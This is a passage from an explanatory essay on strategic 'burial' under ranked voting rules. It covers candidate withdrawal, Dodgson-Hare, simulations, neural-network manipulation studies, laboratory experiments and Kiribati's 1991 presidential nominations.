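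That calculation depends heavily on voters deciding independently. Supporters of one candidate see the same polls and hear the same advice, so if some of them bury, many probably will. In the objection that the calculation answers, the chance of a successful burial is also below 10⁻⁵¹, so nobody would have much reason to learn how to bury. Electowiki's *Dark horse plus 3 rivals* adds that most voters would avoid even a small risk of electing D if they thought he would do serious harm to everyone.

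Some organisations let voters reject a dark horse while still ranking him above a rival. The Debian software project puts a default option on its ballots and eliminates any other option that fails to beat it. If all three factions placed the default option second, above D, D could not win. The default option would win instead, delaying the decision. One participant in *Range Voting* (2007), an exchange on a Debian mailing list, objected that extra candidates could lead voters to place the default option below D.

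### Withdrawing after the vote

Candidates can also respond. After A's supporters bury B in the 100-voter election, C is the only candidate who beats B. If the rules let C withdraw after the count and he does, B beats A 55 to 45. All of C's supporters prefer B to A, so C probably does too.

This option would rarely matter when voters are sincere. If there is a Condorcet winner, removing a losing candidate doesn't change the winner's pairwise results against the others. In Green-Armytage's simulations of three-candidate elections with sincere voters and four issues, a losing candidate could leave the race and get a winner he preferred in 0.1% of elections under minimax, 1.5% under Hare and 9.1% under plurality.

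Crooked Timber's *Some amateur voting theory* (2009) claims that Hare would always elect the Condorcet winner if candidates could withdraw after the vote. It assumes that everyone votes sincerely and that candidates withdraw only if most of their voters prefer the new winner. The claim is right for three candidates. Suppose Hare eliminates the Condorcet winner, B, and A then beats C. B had no more first preferences than A, so B's votes plus half of C's come to at most half the electorate. But B would beat A, so more than half of C's voters must prefer B to A. C therefore has reason to withdraw, and B wins.

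If any candidate may leave or rejoin, the candidates' choices may not settle. *New Results on Equilibria in Strategic Candidacy* (Lang, Maudet and colleagues, 2013) shows that with an odd number of voters and four candidates, there is always a stable set of choices under Condorcet rules. With five candidates, most of the rules studied no longer guarantee one, though Copeland's rule does for any number of candidates.

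### Voting again

A second vote lets everyone react to the first. In *Sequential Elimination vs. Instantaneous Voting*, Bag, Sabourian and Winter (2007) study rules that eliminate one candidate at a time and hold a new ballot after each elimination. They prove that if voters are strategic, the only equilibrium elects the Condorcet winner when there is one. Otherwise, the winner comes from the Smith set.

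The 100-voter election shows why. In a last round with two candidates, nobody gains by voting insincerely. Voters can therefore work out that B will win if A or C is eliminated, and that A will win if B is eliminated. The first ballot is in effect a choice between A and B, and the 55 voters who prefer B can keep him in the race if the rule lets a majority do so.

Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, proposed something less mechanical for committees at his Oxford college in 1876. If the ballots produced a cycle, members would discuss it and could change their votes. If the cycle persisted, there would be no election. Green-Armytage adapted this idea for public elections in 2023 and called the result Dodgson-Hare:

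1. Voters rank the candidates, and a Condorcet winner is elected at once.
2. If there is a cycle, everyone outside the Smith set drops out and any other candidate may withdraw. If one of the remaining candidates now beats all the others, he wins.
3. If the cycle persists, voters rank the remaining candidates again. Candidates may withdraw as before, and if there is still a cycle, the one with the fewest first preferences drops out.
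4. Step 3 repeats until there is a Condorcet winner.

In the election with 45 ABC, 10 BAC, 10 BCA and 35 CBA voters, Condorcet-Hare lets A win if his supporters bury B. Under Dodgson-Hare, C could withdraw and let B beat A. If C refused, the 55 voters who prefer B to A could all rank B first in the second vote. They would first have to realise that the cycle was false, which might be easy here because A and C stand at opposite ends of a spectrum, yet 45 voters claim to rank them first and second.

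### How well does Dodgson-Hare resist strategy?

Green-Armytage proves that if voters and candidates lie on a single line, withdrawals can undo every strategy that defeats a sincere Condorcet winner under Condorcet-Hare. The dark horse must be on the far side of the target from the beneficiary, so he is closer to the target and prefers that the target win.

With two issues, this can fail. Suppose A is at (0, 0), B at (0, 1), C at (2, 0) and C's 35 supporters at (2, 1). C is closer to A than to B, so he would not withdraw to help B, even though his supporters are all closer to B than to A. Green-Armytage places the other voters so that the electorate again has 45 ABC, 10 BAC, 10 BCA and 35 CBA voters. The burial then works unless voters stop it in the second vote.

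He also ran 100,000 simulated elections for each setting, with three candidates who withdraw whenever that produces a winner closer to them. The table gives the share of elections with 999 voters in which no group could gain by voting insincerely.

| Rule | One issue | Two issues | Four issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dodgson-Hare, target never fooled** | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| **Condorcet-Hare** | 81.5% | 93.6% | 97.2% |
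| **Minimax** | 84.0% | 80.4% | 79.7% |
| **Plurality** | 70.8% | 76.5% | 78.6% |
| **Dodgson-Hare, target always fooled** | 70.0% | 66.2% | 66.6% |

The large gap between the two Dodgson-Hare rows comes from what Green-Armytage calls the "cooperative victim strategy", in which voters trick the target into withdrawing. In the election with 35 CBA voters, suppose 32 of A's supporters vote ACB and the other 13 vote BAC. There is a cycle, and A has the fewest first preferences, with 32 to B's 33 and C's 35. If A were eliminated, C would beat B 67 to 33. B prefers A to C, so he may withdraw to stop C, and A would then beat C 55 to 45.

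The plan can work with anywhere from 13 to 29 of A's supporters voting BAC, as long as the rest vote ACB. It depends mainly on B not realising that he was the sincere Condorcet winner. If he stays in the race, A's supporters have only brought C closer to victory.

Green-Armytage thinks most candidates would see through this. That seems likely where good polls exist, since a poll that helped A's supporters plan the deception would also show B that he should be beating C. Without such polls, B might believe the ballots were sincere and withdraw because he thought it was the responsible thing to do. The near-perfect scores also depend on C giving up his own chance of winning whenever he prefers B to A. In a real election, C might hold out for a second vote or bargain with either side.

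## Do voters know enough to bury, and do they do it?

Before A's 45 supporters bury B in the 100-voter election under minimax, they need to know that B is likely to win if they vote sincerely, that A beats the dark horse, C, by enough votes, and that at least 41 of them will join in. Ordinary polls help them judge whether B is likely to win, but A's margin over C is harder to estimate because it depends on the second choices of B's supporters.

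Half of B's 40 supporters rank A above C, so A beats C by 65 to 35. If a poll instead found that 12 of them preferred A and 28 preferred C, A would beat C by 57 to 43. If all 45 of A's supporters then bury B, A wins, because 55 voters oppose A in his worst pairwise contest, compared with 57 for C and 60 for B.

But if the true split is nine to 31, A beats C by only 54 to 46. C then has the smallest defeat, so the same burial elects C. No number of buriers can elect A, and 40 or more will elect C.

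The poll was wrong by three voters in 100, which is about the margin of error in a poll of 1,000 people. A poll of first preferences alone wouldn't help because it would show A on 45, B on 40 and C on 15 in both cases. In the original election, A's supporters have more room for error and can overestimate A's share against C by up to nine points.

How sure voters must be before they bury a candidate depends on how cautious they are. Under a strict test, which *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) credits to Conitzer and colleagues, an insincere vote must do at least as well as the honest one in every situation the voter thinks possible, and better in at least one. Burying B fails this test if A's supporters think the nine-to-31 split is possible. Less cautious voters might still bury B. With the ratings used earlier, doing so gives them a better result on average if the chance of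 electing C is below 40%, the same limit as for the risk of retaliation.

### What neural networks learned from partial information

Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, tested how well a single voter could vote strategically without seeing the other ballots. They trained over 100,000 neural networks to do this under eight voting rules, in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates.

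Each network received one voter's ratings of the candidates and one kind of information about the electorate, such as the first-preference totals, the winner of every pairwise contest or the exact margins. It then chose a ranking for that voter. The researchers measured how much better or worse the result was for her than if she had voted sincerely.

With two of the three methods used to generate elections, large enough networks learned to exploit all eight rules when given only the winner of each pairwise contest. Exact margins added little except under Borda and Black's rule. First-preference totals were much less useful. With six candidates, they were enough to exploit plurality and perhaps Borda, but none of the other rules.

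Borda was highly manipulable, even by fairly small networks. Minimax was among the hardest rules to exploit, along with Split Cycle, a Condorcet rule that removes the weakest victory from every cycle. When voters and candidates had positions on two issues, even the best networks couldn't gain under minimax, Split Cycle or Nanson. A voter can sometimes create a cycle there, but Holliday and colleagues conclude that these chances are rare and hard to learn to exploit.

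The networks could submit any ranking, so the results don't separate burial from other strategies. Under Hare, a network given only the sincere winner achieved 30% to 40% of the gain available to a voter with full information. None of that gain can have come from burial, because Hare is immune to it. Under minimax and Split Cycle, the same information produced almost no gain or a loss.

This is compatible with the simulations of coalitions, where minimax was far more vulnerable than Hare, because a coalition can change a margin more than a single voter can. One burier can change the margin between B and C by only two votes, which matters only if that contest is already very close, while A's 45 supporters can change it by 90. The networks' failure under minimax is reassuring for a committee whose members act alone, but not for an election in which a party can direct thousands of votes.

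### Burial in the laboratory

Experimenters can tell which ballots are insincere because they assign the preferences themselves, by paying each participant a different amount depending on who wins.

Kube and Puppe (2009), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, put 144 people in Bonn into committees of three, which chose among four options by the Borda count. The options got four, three, two or one points from each voter. The preferences were:

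- Voter 1: *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*
- Voter 2: *b*, *a*, *c*, *d*
- Voter 3: *c*, *b*, *a*, *d*

On sincere ballots, *b* wins with 10 points, against 9 for *a* and 8 for *c*. Voter 1 can elect *a* by ranking *b* last and *d* second, which cuts *b* to 8 points. This would earn her an extra €1.50, but *a* then leads both *b* and *c* by only one point. If another voter votes unexpectedly, she could end up with *c* and lose €1.80.

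Voter 1 knew everyone's preferences, while the other two knew only their own. In half of the sessions she voted at the same time as they did. Of the 72 people who made this decision, 10 buried *b* and 17 voted sincerely. Another 34 did the opposite of burying and compromised by putting *b* first, which helped it against *c*. The other 11 cast ballots that are hard to explain.

In the remaining sessions, Voter 1 saw the other two ballots before casting hers. About half of the participants in that role who could get a better result by voting insincerely did so. The payoffs were the same as in the first version, so the low rate of burying there probably reflects doubt about how the others would vote more than moral objection.

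But insincere ballots aren't always strategic. A quarter of the voters who knew only their own preferences still didn't report them truthfully. Kube and Puppe suspect that some of them felt they had to do something more interesting than copy out their preferences. A study that counted every insincere ballot as burial would therefore report a lot of burial that didn't happen.

Kube and Puppe regard one half as an upper limit for real elections, which are more complicated. That may be right for voters who have to work out the strategy themselves. But the participants had no party or newspaper to tell them how to vote, and some may have missed the opportunity.

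Forsythe, Rietz and colleagues (1996), in *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Candidate Elections*, gave voters more practice. Students in Iowa voted in groups of 14, and each group held eight elections in a row with the same candidates. Four voters preferred Orange to Green to Blue, four preferred Green to Orange to Blue, and six preferred Blue and were indifferent between the other two. Everyone knew these numbers. Under the Borda count, the supporters of Orange and Green voted as follows:

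| Ballot | Without polls | With polls |
|---|---|---|
| **Sincere** | 71.9% | 75.8% |
| **Burying the second choice** | 19.3% | 13.5% |
| **Compromising** | 6.5% | 7.8% |
| **Other** | 2.3% | 2.9% |

Burial was more common than compromising here, although much more of it could have elected Blue. If everyone votes sincerely and Blue's supporters divide their second places equally, Orange and Green have 15 points each and Blue has 12. One burier on each side brings all three level on 14. The rate without polls amounts to about one and a half buriers per election.

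The voters also seem to have noticed the danger of electing Blue, since they buried significantly more often when Blue had trailed in the previous poll or election. Blue still won about one election in ten, counting a tie as a fraction of a win.

In a poll, though, the same voters had reason to mislead each other. Supporters of Orange could make Blue look stronger to deter Green's supporters from burying Orange. Under Borda, 57.6% of their poll responses were blank or were ballots that would make no sense in a single real election. In the 42 polls with a clear leader, that candidate went on to win or tie only 18 times. Under plurality, where burial can't work, just 6.8% of the corresponding poll responses were blank or made no sense as real ballots. If this also happened outside the laboratory, burying would be harder under the rules that reward it, because voters would have less reliable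 polls to plan with.

Strategic voting isn't necessarily harmful when voters have bad information. Lehtinen (2007), in *The Borda rule is also intended for dishonest men*, simulated Borda voters who acted on unreliable signals about each other. On average, their strategic votes still elected candidates with higher total utility than sincere votes did. That result covers strategic voting in general, so compromising may explain it as much as burial does.

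*Voting systems and strategic manipulation* (Bassi, 2015) compared plurality, approval and Borda. Borda produced the fewest sincere votes, but also the fewest votes that were the best response to how others voted. Voters may therefore be willing to depart from their true ranking without doing so effectively. *Strategic, Sincere, and Heuristics Voting under Four Election Rules* similarly finds that laboratory voters act strategically when the calculation is fairly easy, and otherwise use rules of thumb or vote sincerely.

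### Kiribati's missing candidates

The clearest real-world case of burial comes from Kiribati, a Pacific island state whose parliament nominates the candidates for president. Under the original law, which is in PacLII's online collection of Pacific legislation, each member of parliament ranked four candidates in a secret ballot. A first preference was worth four points, a second three, and so on. The four candidates with the most points advanced to a popular election.

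In 1991 there were eight contenders. The government and a group of independents agreed to support each other's leaders, Teatao Teannaki and Roniti Teiwaki, and to keep out two popular rivals, Teburoro Tito and Tewareka Tentoa. Members of the two groups gave their middle preferences to weaker candidates from their own ranks. The main results were:

| Candidate | First preferences | Points | Nominated |
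|---|---|---|---|
| **Teannaki** | 16 | 78 | Yes |
| **Teiwaki** | 12 | 69 | Yes |
| **Boanareke** (dark horse) | 0 | 68 | Yes |
| **Tinga** (dark horse) | 0 | 63 | Yes |
| **Tito** | 10 | 53 | No |
| **Tentoa** | 3 | 22 | No |

Of the 41 members, 26 left Tito off their ballots. Tito and Tentoa would both have been nominated if the places had gone to the four candidates with the most first preferences. The two dark horses went home to their islands and didn't campaign. Together they won less than 10% of the popular vote, and Teannaki became president.

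Unlike a mass electorate, the members could negotiate directly and had little to fear from their dark horses. There were four places to fill, so the dark horses could win places without pushing out the candidates the plotters wanted, and voters could reject the dark horses later.

The Maneaba ni Maungatabu's *Election of the Beretitenti (Amendment) Act 2002* changed the procedure so that members of parliament cast a single vote in each of two rounds. But a disciplined majority can still fill the shortlist with token candidates, without burying anyone. RNZ's *Taneti Maamau in pole position to be president again* (2024) reports that the ruling party used its 33 of the 45 seats to choose all four presidential candidates, and that critics called three of them dummies.

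Nauru, another Pacific state, has used a relative of the Borda count for its parliament since 1971. A first preference is worth 1 point, a second 1/2, a third 1/3, and so on. This makes burial less powerful. In a field of ten, moving a rival from second place to last lowers the rival's score by 0.4 points, compared with 0.8 if the places were worth 1, 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0.1. There is little evidence on whether Nauruans bury.

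### What can ballots reveal?

A ballot marked ACB looks the same whether the voter sincerely prefers C to B or is burying B. A cycle isn't proof of burial either, because sincere preferences can form one.

Under a Condorcet rule, if some voters successfully bury a sincere Condorcet winner and everyone else votes sincerely, the ballots have no Condorcet winner. So if the ballots do have one, no such burial succeeded. Voters might still have tried one and failed, or even elected the dark horse.

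When there is a cycle, investigators could look for rankings that make little political sense, such as 45 ballots that put candidates from opposite ends of the spectrum first and second. But voters who care about several issues might sincerely vote this way. Surveys or an earlier Hare election in which A's supporters ranked B above C would be stronger evidence of burial. Surveys taken close to the vote would be less reliable if people used them to mislead each other, as in Iowa.

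### Is burial realistic in a large election?

There is very little evidence from real elections about whether voters bury. The most common rules for electing one person to public office are plurality, two-round runoff and Hare, which are all immune to burial. As of 2023, no public elections used Condorcet rules, and there is no known adoption since. Organisations such as the Debian software project use them, but they have few members, and their elections are weak evidence of how people would vote in a contest between national parties.

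Juho (2008), writing on the election-methods mailing list, had repeatedly asked experts for a believable case in which burial would work in a large public election. Juho had seen none and took this as a good sign for Condorcet rules. In a real electorate, nobody controls how a whole faction votes, and nobody knows exactly what the others will do. Examples with a few blocs of identical voters leave out both problems. Kevin Venzke replied that a voting rule should also behave properly in simple situations, which will still occur under a Condorcet rule.

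Burial is hard to coordinate, which is a good argument for minimax in the 100-voter election, where five of A's 45 supporters can make it fail by listing only A. The argument is weaker where burial needs a smaller share of A's supporters, as in the Condorcet-Hare example with 35 CBA voters (16 of 45) and the Borda example with 60 BAC voters (21 of 40).

The lack of examples is even weaker evidence. Voters have had almost no chance to bury successfully in large elections, so we would expect few cases even if many people were willing to try. This explains the lack of examples, but it gives no reason to think that burial would become common.

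Smith argues that voters under a Condorcet rule would rank their preferred major candidate first and the other major candidate last, whatever they thought of the minor candidates. If enough of them did so, no third party could win, and the rule would be little better than plurality. He cites Australia, where he says a huge share of voters already rank the major parties this way under Hare.

But burying achieves nothing under Hare, so Australians can't have learned the habit by seeing it work. Smith also notes that many of them follow the "how to vote" cards that parties hand out, which is a simpler explanation for the habit. The Australian evidence suggests that voters will copy their party's ranking, whether or not they would think of burying on their own.

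That is close to the one situation that worries Juho, in which voters are content to rank the candidates as party managers tell them, perhaps because the rules require a full ranking. By following a card, A's supporters could supply the 41 buriers they need under minimax without any of them understanding the plan. But B's and C's supporters would also learn of the plan from the card and could then change their own votes.
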